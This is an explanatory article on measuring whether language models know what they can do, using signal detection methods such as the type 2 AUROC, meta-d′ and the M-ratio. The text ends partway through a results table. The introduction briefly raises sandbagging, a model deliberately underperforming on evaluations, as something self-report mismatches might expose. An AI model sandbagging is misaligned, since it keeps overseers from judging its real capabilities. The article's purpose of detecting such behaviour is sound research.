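# Measuring whether language models know what they can do, using metacognitive signal detection methods

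## Self-reports of capability, and the difference between sensitivity and bias

Metacognition is the ability to monitor and judge one's own thinking. Psychologists have studied it since the nineteenth century, mostly by giving people a task and asking how sure they are of each answer. In 1911, Henmon concluded that people are generally more accurate when they are more confident, but that confidence is not a reliable guide to accuracy. Later research largely supports this conclusion, according to Fleming and Lau (2014) in *How to measure metacognition*.

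Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise the same problem. A user can ask a model whether it can fix a bug or draft a contract, and the model will reply with a yes, a no or a percentage. At least three practices depend on how accurate that reply is. Deferral means declining a task or passing it to a person or another system, and it helps only if the model reports low confidence on the tasks it would get wrong. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, and the model's estimate of its own chances of success might add to the test results. Sandbagging means deliberately scoring below one's ability on an evaluation, and a mismatch between a model's stated ability and its score might help to expose it.

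Accurate self-assessment can make an AI agent safer, but it can also increase the agent's potential for misuse. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that foresees its own failures is more open to misuse. Every model they tested overestimated how often it would succeed, yet most did better than chance at telling which tasks they would complete and which they would fail. These results describe two different aspects of self-assessment, which need separate names.

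### Type 1 tasks and type 2 judgments

The type 1 task is the task itself, such as answering a question or writing a program. A type 2 judgment is a judgment about one's own success at the type 1 task, usually given as a confidence rating. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well those ratings separate successes from failures. Metacognitive bias is the tendency to report high or low confidence regardless of actual performance. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. With perfect calibration, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

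Two models can have the same bias, or overall level of confidence, but differ in calibration, though writers often use the two terms interchangeably. If both models report 85% confidence on average, but one succeeds 85% of the time and the other 60%, only the less accurate one is overconfident.

Sensitivity can be perfect even when calibration is very poor. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) imagine a participant who reports 100% confidence in every correct response and 99% in every incorrect one. Someone who knew this pattern could identify every error, but someone who took the 99% at face value would think the incorrect responses were almost certainly right.

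An evaluator can therefore learn very little from a single statement about ability. Fleming and Lau make this point about people who rate their own memory on a scale from 1 to 10. If a person's rating is far from their test results, they might be reluctant to admit a weakness, which is bias, or unaware of it, which is a lack of sensitivity, and a single rating isn't enough to tell which. The same applies to a model's self-report that it is good at programming. To separate bias from sensitivity, a researcher needs many type 1 tasks with a type 2 judgment on each.

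### When and how a model reports its confidence

A model can estimate its chances at two moments. In-advance confidence comes before it attempts the task, and after-the-fact confidence comes once it has produced an answer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, a method for training models to report both, write them as two different probabilities:

- in-advance: P(success | task)
- after-the-fact: P(success | task, reasoning, answer)

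Suppose a model solves a certain problem on six attempts out of ten. Before each attempt, its confidence should be 60%. After an attempt, its confidence should ideally be high if the solution is correct and low if it is wrong, because the model now has the solution to inspect. Confidence reported in advance is therefore based on less information, but it is the only kind available before anyone has spent time or taken a risk on the attempt.

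The distinction between predicting performance and rating it afterwards comes from research on people. *Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni and colleagues, 2016) cites several lines of evidence that the two kinds of judgment rely on distinct cues or cognitive resources. *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments* (Otomo and Kawachi, 2026) reports that studies typically find predictions less accurate than retrospective ratings.

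Where a confidence number comes from matters as much as when it is collected. Verbal confidence is what the model states in words or figures ("I'm 70% sure"). Token-probability confidence is taken from the probabilities the model computes as it writes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, so on a multiple-choice question a researcher can read off the probability of the option it chose. For open-ended answers, the researcher can use a method called P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true or false and records the probability of the word "true". A third method asks the same question many times and treats agreement among the answers as confidence.

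These sources can disagree sharply about the same answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in one conversational question-answering experiment, before the user pushed back, verbal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, while token probabilities and P(True) separated them well. Verbal confidence was also about 30 percentage points below accuracy, so models are not always overconfident.

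A model's reported confidence also depends on how the question is worded. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models from the Qwen2.5 family for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a choice among five verbal labels, and a decision to answer or pass, with points deducted for errors. The highest rank correlation between any two formats was 0.25, lower than we would expect if all three measured one stable quantity. On the numerical scale, 13,121 of 15,000 ratings were 90 or more, but the models passed on about a quarter of those same questions.

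For many engineering purposes, researchers can sensibly ignore what models state and read the token probabilities instead. This does not answer the original question of whether models know what they can do, however, because an outside observer extracts those probabilities, and most people who rely on a model see only its words.

### Why good calibration can be uninformative

Two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions. Model A reports 90% confidence every time and gets 90 right. Model B gets 80 right, and reports 95% confidence on each of those and 60% on each of its 20 errors.

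Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding mistakes. A person with time to check 20 of its answers would have to pick them at random, and would catch two of the ten errors on average. Model B is miscalibrated at both confidence levels, because the answers it marks 95% are always right and those it marks 60% are always wrong. But a person who checks the 20 answers marked 60% will catch every error it made.

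Model B's fault is also easier to repair. Given a record of its past answers, a user could relabel 95% as 100% and 60% as 0%, and Model B would then be perfectly calibrated on similar questions. Relabelling can't help with Model A, because it reports the same number for every question.

Machine-learning researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

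ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Model A has one occupied bin with no gap, so its ECE is 0. Model B's ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16. Lower is better, so Model A has the better score. ECE measures only how closely each confidence level matches the accuracy at that level, so using more than one level doesn't in itself improve the score. Both Finlay and colleagues and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, warn that any model that always states its average accuracy gets a perfect score. Because the formula uses absolute gaps, it also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes.

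The Brier score, another common measure, is less easily fooled. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Model A scores 0.090 and Model B 0.074, so here Model B comes out ahead (lower is again better) despite its extra errors. Statisticians split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

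Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level is from the overall accuracy. It is 0 for Model A and 0.16 for Model B. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy.

This reversal also happens with real models. On 842 factual and mathematical questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared agreement among ten sampled answers with verbal confidence, which they took from the five labels and converted to calibrated probabilities. Verbal confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070) but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score. The models answered 28% of the questions correctly, and their verbal confidence mostly stayed close to that figure, much as Model A's does. These models are tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers may not hold for stronger ones, but the weakness of ECE comes from its formula and applies to any model.

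Training can also improve calibration without improving sensitivity. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model with a reward that penalised the squared gap between confidence and outcome. Its ECE fell, but its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones did not improve. They argue that this kind of training can only reinforce responses the model already produces, and untrained models gave confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, so there were few low ratings to reinforce. The model learned to shift among a few high values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

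### Measuring sensitivity with the type 2 AUROC

The usual measure of sensitivity is the type 2 AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success got higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Model A scores 0.5 because every comparison is a tie, and Model B scores 1.

In a less extreme case, a model gives six answers. Four are right, with confidence of 95, 90, 80 and 70, and two are wrong, with confidence of 80 and 60. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight comparisons. Compared with the wrong answer at 80, two right answers have higher confidence, one ties and one has lower confidence, for 2.5 points. All four right answers have higher confidence than the wrong answer at 60, for 4 points. The type 2 AUROC is 6.5 ÷ 8, or about 0.81.

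The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the curve shows what happens when a user trusts only answers at or above some level of confidence:

| Trust answers at or above | Right answers trusted | Wrong answers trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| 90 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| 80 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| 70 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| 60 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

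If we plot the share of right answers trusted against the share of wrong answers trusted and join the points, starting from the bottom left corner, the area under the curve is 0.81, the same as before. Each row is also a possible rule for when to defer. A user who cannot tolerate any errors would set the threshold at 90 and defer four of the six answers, two of which were right.

Type 2 AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence ratings. If every rating had been 30 points lower, the model would have been underconfident instead of overconfident, but its type 2 AUROC would still be 0.81. Type 2 AUROC therefore measures sensitivity separately from bias, which ECE cannot do.

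The type 2 AUROC also rises when the type 1 task gets easier. Someone who guesses every answer gets some right by luck, and no amount of self-knowledge could identify which ones. Difficulty still affects the score when accuracy is well above chance. In the standard model of a two-choice task, the evidence varies from trial to trial along a bell curve. An ideal observer's confidence follows the strength of that evidence exactly, so its self-knowledge is as good as it can be at any level of difficulty. Yet its type 2 AUROC is about 0.66 on a task where its accuracy is 69%, and about 0.80 on an easier task where its accuracy is 84%.

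*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared human data from hard and easy versions of the same tasks and found that the type 2 AUROC was an average of 2.29 standard deviations higher on the easy versions, a very large effect. It also rose by about half a standard deviation when Rahnev recoded people's ratings to raise their overall confidence, so in practice the measure isn't fully independent of bias either.

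A higher type 2 AUROC therefore doesn't by itself show that one model has better self-knowledge than another, because the model with the higher score may just be better at the task. Servajean and Servajean raise this objection to almost all earlier work on the sensitivity of language models. It is especially serious for comparisons between old and new models, which usually differ in ability. Researchers want to measure metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to what performance on the type 1 task makes possible. Psychologists developed meta-d′ and the M-ratio for this purpose, and both compare the observed ratings with those of an ideal observer.

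### How models compare with people

The same difficulty affects claims that models know themselves about as well as people do. In their review, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) report that people and models both tend to be overconfident on the same tasks and can reach similar sensitivity. They add that this comparison comes from a study by Cash and colleagues, which used the type 2 AUROC without controlling for accuracy. Similar scores could hide a real difference in self-knowledge if the tasks were easier for one group.

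Feedback can improve people's calibration, but Steyvers and Peters find no evidence that it improves their sensitivity. In language models, fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, can improve both calibration and sensitivity. The gains partly carry over to other subjects and question formats, but not between rating one's confidence in a single answer and choosing which of two questions one is more likely to get right. A general ability to assess oneself should help with both tasks, so the gains look more like skill at a particular kind of report.

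Developers commonly train models on human preferences between responses, and people often prefer the response that sounds confident, whether or not it is more accurate. Steyvers and Peters also suggest that this is why models so rarely voice doubt. If they are right, part of the bias in self-reports comes from raters' preference for confident responses and is weak evidence of what information the model has.

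These measures relate a model's reports to outcomes and do not settle whether it experiences anything like certainty or doubt. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) discusses the view, held by some researchers, that language models have no real metacognition and merely reproduce patterns from their training data. Accepting or rejecting that view does not change the type 2 AUROC calculated from the same answers. Measurement and experience can differ in people too. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone who vividly hallucinates a target and may report it with great confidence but be wrong, showing low sensitivity despite having a real conscious experience.

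## How meta-d′ and the M-ratio are calculated

Meta-d′ is the type 1 sensitivity, or d′, that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Unlike the type 2 AUROC, it corrects for a model's ability by putting confidence and performance in the same units. Dividing meta-d′ by the model's actual d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 when the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the answers and 0 when they reflect none of it.

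Both measures come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence. The theory separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from its tendency to favor one answer over the other.

### Sensitivity and criterion in a two-choice task

Suppose a language model reads 2,000 short programs, half of which contain a bug, and answers "bug" or "no bug" for each. Its hit rate is the share of buggy programs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean programs it flags.

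The theory assumes that each program gives the model some amount of internal evidence, x, and that higher values favour "bug". Across programs, x forms two overlapping bell curves (normal distributions), one for clean programs and one for buggy ones. In the simplest version, both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and zero lies halfway between their means. The distance between the means is d′. The model answers "bug" whenever x is above its criterion, c.

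Nobody can observe x, but the hit and false-alarm rates are enough to work out d′ and c. The mean for buggy programs is d′/2, so the share of them with evidence above c is Φ(d′/2 − c), where Φ(a) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a. The function z reverses Φ by turning a proportion back into a position on the curve, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) = 1 and z(0.16) = −1. Applying it to both rates gives:

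- z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c
- z(false-alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

With a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2 and c is 0. If the model is then told that missed bugs are serious, it may flag programs more readily, and its rates might rise to 0.93 and 0.31. The z values would then be 1.5 and −0.5, so c would fall to −0.5 but d′ would still be 2. Accuracy would drop from 84% to 81%, although the model could tell buggy programs from clean ones as well as before.

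### How the same evidence produces confidence

*Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) extends the theory to confidence by adding criteria on either side of c. Evidence just above c could easily have come from a clean program, but evidence far above it rarely does, so an ideal observer is more confident the further x lies from c. If the observer has only two confidence ratings, high and low, it needs one confidence criterion for "bug" answers and another for "no bug" answers.

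If d′ = 2, c = 0, and the confidence criteria are at +1 and −1, the evidence is above 0 for 84.1% of buggy programs and above 1 for 50.0%. The observer is therefore highly confident on 50.0 ÷ 84.1 = 59% of its correct "bug" answers. Among clean programs, the evidence is above 0 for 15.9% and above 1 for 2.3%, so the observer is highly confident on 2.3 ÷ 15.9 = 14% of its incorrect "bug" answers. By symmetry, the percentages are the same for correct and incorrect "no bug" answers.

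When c is 0 and both confidence criteria lie at a distance k from it, the general formulas are:

- high confidence when correct = Φ(d′/2 − k) ÷ Φ(d′/2)
- high confidence when wrong = Φ(−d′/2 − k) ÷ Φ(−d′/2)

An observer with d′ = 2 can use "high" more or less freely by changing k:

| Distance k | Highly confident when correct | Highly confident when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 92% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 42% |
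| 1 | 59% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 4% |

These pairs are points on the observer's type 2 ROC curve. The observer can move along the curve by becoming more or less willing to report high confidence, but it needs better evidence to reach a point above the curve. Together, d′ and c determine the whole curve for each type of answer. Each value of d′ gives a different curve, so a researcher can also work backwards from confidence ratings to the d′ that would produce them.

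### Three models with the same accuracy

Three hypothetical models all have a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and therefore the same d′ and c. They differ only in their confidence:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident when correct | 59% | 92% | 45% |
| Highly confident when wrong | 14% | 67% | 22% |
| Highly confident overall | 52% | 88% | 41% |
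| d′ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta-d′ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| M-ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Model 1 is the ideal observer from the worked example, with confidence criteria at ±1. Its ratings match those expected from a d′ of 2, so its meta-d′ is 2 and its M-ratio is 2 ÷ 2 = 1.

Model 2 has moved its confidence criteria in to ±0.25. The evidence is above 0.25 for 77.3% of buggy programs and 10.6% of clean ones, so the model is highly confident in 77.3 ÷ 84.1 = 92% of its correct "buggy" answers and 10.6 ÷ 15.9 = 67% of its incorrect ones. Its ratings still lie on the curve for d′ = 2, so its sensitivity is unchanged, and its high confidence on errors reflects a change in bias rather than poor self-knowledge.

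Model 3 falls below that curve. An ideal observer with d′ = 2 that was highly confident on 45% of its correct answers would be highly confident on only 6% of its errors, not 22%. To find Model 3's meta-d′, we can lower the ideal observer's d′ and adjust k each time to keep the first figure at 45%:

| d′ of the ideal observer | Highly confident when correct | Highly confident when wrong |
|---|---|---|
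| 2 | 45% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 45% | 13% |
| 1 | 45% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 33% |
| 0 | 45% | 45% |

The formulas match Model 3's confidence ratings when d′ = 1 and k = 1, which gives 30.9 ÷ 69.1 = 45% and 6.7 ÷ 30.9 = 22%. Its meta-d′ is therefore 1. The d′ for its answers is 2, so its M-ratio is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5.

Model 3 is also a little less confident overall than Model 1, but that isn't why its M-ratio is lower. If it reported high confidence more often, it might do so on 56% of its correct answers and 32% of its errors. Its overall rate of high confidence would then be 52%, the same as Model 1's, but its meta-d′ would still be 1, so the two models would have the same bias and differ only in sensitivity.

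Model 2 uses its evidence as well as Model 1 does, but subtracting the two percentages would rank it well below Model 1 and close to Model 3. The gap between correct answers and errors is 45 points for Model 1, 25 for Model 2 and 23 for Model 3.

### How psychologists arrived at meta-d′

Researchers have distinguished type 1 from type 2 tasks since at least 1959, when Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner analysed both. One way to measure type 2 sensitivity is to reuse the formula for d′, with the rate of high confidence on correct answers as the hit rate and the rate of high confidence on wrong answers as the false-alarm rate. In 2001, Kunimoto, Miller and Pashler proposed a measure of this kind, usually called type 2 d′.

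Type 2 d′ fails the three-model test. It is 1.30 for Model 1 and 0.97 for Model 2, although the two models differ only in how freely they use the high rating. The formula assumes two normal curves of equal width, one for correct answers and one for errors. Galvin, Podd, Drga and Whitmore showed in 2003 that these curves can't be normal if the evidence for the two stimuli is normal, because the criterion cuts each stimulus's bell curve in two and the pieces are no longer bell-shaped.

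Galvin and colleagues also worked out the type 2 ROC curve that an ideal observer should produce. Maniscalco and Lau built on this work in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (2012), which presented meta-d′ as a measure unaffected by response bias or type 1 sensitivity. Rounis and colleagues had published an early form of the measure in 2010.

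Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, then tested the competing measures mathematically. For an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, type 2 d′ could be 0.40 or 0.95 depending only on where the observer placed its criteria, and extreme placements could make it negative. Meta-d′ stayed at 1, because it is defined to equal d′ when answers and confidence come from the same evidence. In the more informative tests, the observer had weaker or stronger evidence for its confidence than for its answers. Meta-d′ fell below d′ when the evidence for confidence was weaker and rose above it when that evidence was stronger, and in both cases it changed little when the criteria moved.

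The following year, in *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau defined metacognitive efficiency as meta-d′ relative to d′. They interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence available for the decision is lost when the observer judges its confidence. The 30% refers to the quality of the evidence in signal-to-noise units, not to the share of ratings that are wrong.

Meta-d′ and the M-ratio can rank observers differently. Maniscalco and Lau give the example of two observers who both have a meta-d′ of 1, while one has a d′ of 1 and the other a d′ of 2. Their ratings separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, which is what matters to someone deciding which answers to trust. But the first observer has an M-ratio of 1 and the second has an M-ratio of 0.5, which means the second uses only half of its evidence when rating its answers.

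### Fitting meta-d′ to real ratings

The three models are unusually easy to fit because their "bug" and "no bug" answers are symmetrical. Real observers often use the high rating more freely for one answer than for the other. Even with only two confidence levels, the researcher then has to match four percentages (correct and incorrect, for each answer) by adjusting three numbers, meta-d′ and one confidence criterion on each side. There is usually no exact solution, so the researcher looks for the best approximation.

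The usual method is maximum likelihood. For any candidate meta-d′ and set of confidence criteria, the theory gives the probability of each rating, given the stimulus and the answer. The likelihood of the data is the product of these probabilities over all the trials:

L = ∏ P(rating | stimulus, answer)^(number of times it occurred)

A computer searches for the values that maximize L. The probabilities are for the ratings only, given the answers, so the fit models confidence but not accuracy.

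The search also needs a rule for setting the type 1 criterion at each candidate meta-d′. Maniscalco and Lau hold the relative criterion, c′ = c ÷ d′, at its observed value. Suppose an observer has a d′ of 3 and a c of 1, so c′ is one third. When the candidate meta-d′ is 1, the means of the two curves are at −0.5 and +0.5, and the criterion moves to one third. It stays between the two means, as before, and the fitted observer has a response bias similar to the real one's. If the criterion stayed at 1, it would be beyond both means, and the fitted observer would answer "bug" only 19% of the time, compared with 35% for the real one.

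Fitting "bug" and "no bug" answers separately also prevents uneven confidence criteria from looking like poor sensitivity. Suppose Model 1 moved its criteria from ±1 to −1.5 and +0.76. It would still be highly confident on 14% of its errors, but on 54% of its correct answers instead of 59%. Its ratings would look worse when pooled over both answers, although the curve for each answer would be unchanged. Meta-d′ attributes this difference to where the observer puts its criteria. Coordinating the criteria well is arguably part of metacognitive skill, and Maniscalco and Lau accept that the approach of Galvin and colleagues, which counts it as sensitivity, may be preferable for some purposes.

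Maximum likelihood gives a single best estimate for each observer. Stephen Fleming's Bayesian alternative, HMeta-d, gives a range of plausible values with a probability for each. Its hierarchical form treats each person's M-ratio as a draw from a group distribution, and estimates the individual M-ratios and the group distribution together. This moves the estimate for someone with few trials closer to the group average, so one noisy result has less effect. Researchers who fit a language model on its own don't benefit from the grouping, but they still get the range. Servajean and Servajean used HMeta-d this way, and counted a model's confidence as less than ideal only if the range for its M-ratio was clearly below 1.

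All these methods are less reliable when percentages are close to 0 or 100, because z changes steeply there and a few ratings can change the estimate a lot. Barrett and colleagues suggest keeping the hit and false-alarm rates between 5% and 95%, including those implied by the fit. In their simulations with 50 trials per person, the estimates were biased, and the direction of the bias depended on which extreme cases they excluded. In one example with 300 trials, the bias was close to zero. Measuring very able models takes many more trials, because they make few errors to rate. On a task where d′ was above 3, Servajean and Servajean used 20,000 sentences per model, which they chose after testing with simulated data.

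When d′ is very low, an imprecise estimate of meta-d′ can also distort the M-ratio. For example, if d′ is 0.2 and meta-d′ is estimated at 0.6, the M-ratio is 3. *How to measure metacognition* recommends either taking the logarithm of the ratio or using the difference, meta-d′ − d′.

### What the calculation assumes

The method is designed for tasks with two possible answers, because it calculates d′ from a pair of evidence curves. Questions with ten options and free-response questions don't provide that pair. Researchers can relabel free responses as "correct" and "incorrect" and run the software, but the result no longer measures metacognitive efficiency.

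The method also assumes that the evidence for each kind of stimulus follows a normal curve, which is most plausible when all the questions are about equally hard. Test sets for language models often mix questions a model knows well with questions it can only guess at. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) discusses an extreme case, taken from Rahnev and Fleming, in which an observer is certain of some answers and guesses the rest. Suppose a model knows 68% of the answers and guesses the other 32%, getting half of those right. Its accuracy is 84%, like that of the three models above. If it reports high confidence exactly when it knows the answer, it will be highly confident on 81% of its correct answers and on none of its errors. No ideal observer with a finite d′ can do that, so the model's M-ratio is infinite. Distinguishing known answers from guesses is a real and useful kind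 of self-knowledge, but the infinite M-ratio reflects the mix of questions more than how well the model uses its evidence.

Another assumption is that the two curves are equally wide. Buggy programs might vary more than clean ones, for example, because some bugs are glaring and others subtle. The usual check is the z-ROC, a plot of z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) at several criteria. Confidence ratings can supply the extra points. If we count only highly confident "bug" answers as "bug", we get the rates of a more cautious observer, and if we count everything except highly confident "no bug" answers, we get those of a less cautious one. For Model 1 this gives:

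| Answers counted as "bug" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident "bug" only | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 | −2 |
| All "bug" answers | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1 | −1 |
| All but highly confident "no bug" | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 |

The points form a straight line with a slope of 1. In general, the slope is the standard deviation of the evidence for clean programs divided by that for buggy ones, so a slope below 1 suggests that the evidence for buggy programs is more variable.

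Unequal variance can push the M-ratio below 1 even when confidence uses all the information behind the answer. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer whose answers and confidence came from the same evidence, with a z-ROC slope of 0.7. The standard analysis gave a d′ of 1.7 and a meta-d′ of 1.47, for an M-ratio of about 0.86. When they fitted the two answers separately, meta-d′ was 1.05 for one and 2.40 for the other.

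A researcher who finds a slope of about 0.7 can't tell from the slope alone whether the evidence varies unequally or the observer judges their own accuracy less well for one of the two answers. In another simulation, Maniscalco and Lau kept the two curves equally wide but added noise to the evidence behind confidence for one answer, and the best-fitting slope was 0.75. Servajean and Servajean note that equal variance is easier to justify when each trial shows two items side by side, one of each kind, and the observer chooses between them.

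The last assumption is that the ideal observer uses the same evidence for its answer and its confidence. Real observers may not, and the M-ratio is meant to detect this, but it doesn't reveal the cause. When Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer with a d′ of 2 and added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the evidence behind its confidence, its meta-d′ fell to 1.07. Confidence criteria that shift from trial to trial also lower meta-d′. A language model with an M-ratio of 0.5 might have lost information before judging how confident to be, or it might judge this well but report it erratically.

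### How an M-ratio can exceed 1

An M-ratio above 1 means that the confidence ratings contain more information about accuracy than d′ predicts. One explanation is that the observer gained information after answering. People sometimes notice a mistake right after making it, and a language model could also detect one if it answers immediately and then reasons before giving its confidence.

Dayan simulated this by dividing the observer into an "actor", who answers, and a "rater", who sees a blurred copy of the actor's evidence plus some private information. With a d′ of 1, the M-ratio was 1.7 when the private information was noisy and 4.5 when it was accurate. In the second case, the rater could often tell that the actor had made a mistake. An ideal observer in the standard theory never rates its own answer as more likely wrong than right, because it would have given the other answer.

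Besides extra information, a mix of easy and hard questions can push the M-ratio above 1, as can a very small d′, or unequal variance when the analysis covers only one type of answer. Before crediting a language model with unusual insight because of a high M-ratio, researchers therefore need to check how much the questions varied in difficulty and whether the model had a chance to reconsider.

### A measure that needs no model of the evidence

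Dayan proposes an alternative, meta-𝓘, that makes no assumption about bell curves or criteria. It measures how much learning the confidence rating reduces our uncertainty about whether the answer is correct. The unit is the bit. If an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and if we already know the outcome it is 0. For an accuracy of p, the uncertainty, or entropy, is:

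h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Meta-𝓘 is the entropy of correctness minus the average entropy that remains once we know the confidence, a quantity known as mutual information. Dayan's worked example uses one person's judgments of whether a briefly shown striped patch was tilted left or right:

| Confidence | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 415 | 5 | 98.8% | 0.0932 |
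| Low | 440 | 138 | 76.1% | 0.7930 |
| All answers | 855 | 143 | 85.7% | 0.5928 |

Of the 998 ratings, 420 were high and 578 low, so the average remaining entropy is (420 ÷ 998) × 0.0932 + (578 ÷ 998) × 0.7930 = 0.4985 bits. Meta-𝓘 is 0.5928 − 0.4985 = 0.0943 bits. Dividing by the original 0.5928 bits gives 0.16, so knowing this person's confidence ratings removes 16% of the uncertainty about whether their answers were correct. Dayan calls this normalised measure meta-𝓘2r.

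Meta-𝓘 ranks the three hypothetical models differently from the M-ratio. Confidence removes 13% of the uncertainty for Model 1, 7% for Model 2 and 4% for Model 3. Models 1 and 2 have equally good evidence, but Model 2's rating is "high" 88% of the time, and a rating that rarely changes carries little information. If both models reported their confidence on a fine enough scale, the difference would disappear. Meta-𝓘 therefore measures what a user can learn from the ratings as given, whereas meta-d′ estimates the quality of the evidence behind them.

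More confidence levels raise meta-𝓘 if the observer uses them well, which is not true of meta-d′. The names of the levels don't affect meta-𝓘, so an observer who always said "high" when wrong and "low" when right would get a perfect score. This could be convenient for an engineer who plans to relabel the ratings, but it makes meta-𝓘 a poor test of whether a model's statements mean what they appear to mean. Meta-𝓘 also tends to be too high in small samples, because it counts chance patterns as information. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling the ratings among the answers many times and subtracting the average score of the shuffled data.

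Dividing by entropy doesn't fully correct for ability either. Dayan calculates that an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 has 0.89 bits of uncertainty about whether its answer is correct, and that its confidence ratings remove only 0.052 bits of this, or about 6%, even on a continuous scale. Model 1 is also ideal but has a d′ of 2, and its ratings remove 13% with only two levels. The M-ratio would correctly be 1 for both, since both are ideal.

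Dayan's other normalised measure, meta-𝓘1r, divides by the information that an ideal observer with the same d′ would provide. It stays close to the M-ratio when the rater has little private information, but it again requires a d′, and therefore a two-choice task. Only the measure that divides by entropy can be used for open-ended questions, and *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses it for them in place of the M-ratio.

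## How well the measures work on human data

The theory behind meta-d′ and the M-ratio assumes tidy bell curves and fixed criteria, and people's confidence ratings may follow neither. The broadest check on real data is Rahnev's 2025 comparison of 17 measures. Nine were already in use:

- the type 2 AUROC, meta-d′, the M-ratio and the difference meta-d′ − d′
- gamma, a rank correlation between confidence and accuracy, and phi, the ordinary correlation
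- the gap between average confidence on right and on wrong answers
- meta-noise and meta-uncertainty, which come from newer models of how people form confidence

Rahnev made the other eight measures by extending the M-ratio's correction to the type 2 AUROC, gamma, phi and the confidence gap. Each of these four has a ratio version, which divides the observed score by the score that signal detection theory predicts from the person's d′ and criteria, and a difference version, which subtracts the predicted score from the observed one.

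The six datasets came from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments. They cover 1,072 people, who each completed 210 to 4,900 trials. All the tasks were two-choice judgments about images, such as which of two squares held more dots.

### The corruption test

If confidence ratings become less informative, a valid measure of metacognition should fall. Rahnev tested this by altering 2%, 4% or 6% of the trials in real data, lowering confidence by one point on correct answers and raising it by one point on errors. All 17 measures fell. In a dataset with 3,000 trials per person, meta-d′ averaged 1.14 on the original data. It fell to 0.98 with 2% of trials altered, a drop of 14%, to 0.84 with 4%, and to 0.72 with 6%.

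This test is fairly easy to pass, since almost any statistic that rewards higher confidence on right answers would do so. The test is more informative about precision. Rahnev divided each drop in score by the measure's normal variation between blocks of unaltered trials. Across the 17 measures, altering 2% of trials lowered the score by an average of 0.35 standard deviations in blocks of 50 trials, 0.50 in blocks of 100, 0.70 in blocks of 200 and 1.04 in blocks of 400. With 50 trials, a drop of this size would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. The values grow roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so doubling the precision takes four times as many trials.

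Sixteen of the measures were about equally precise, and only meta-uncertainty was clearly worse. Rahnev suspects that measurement error limits precision, in which case a better formula won't improve it much for the same number of trials.

### Dependence on task difficulty

Rahnev next compared each measure on the hardest and easiest stimuli in three datasets. The effect sizes below are Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

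| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
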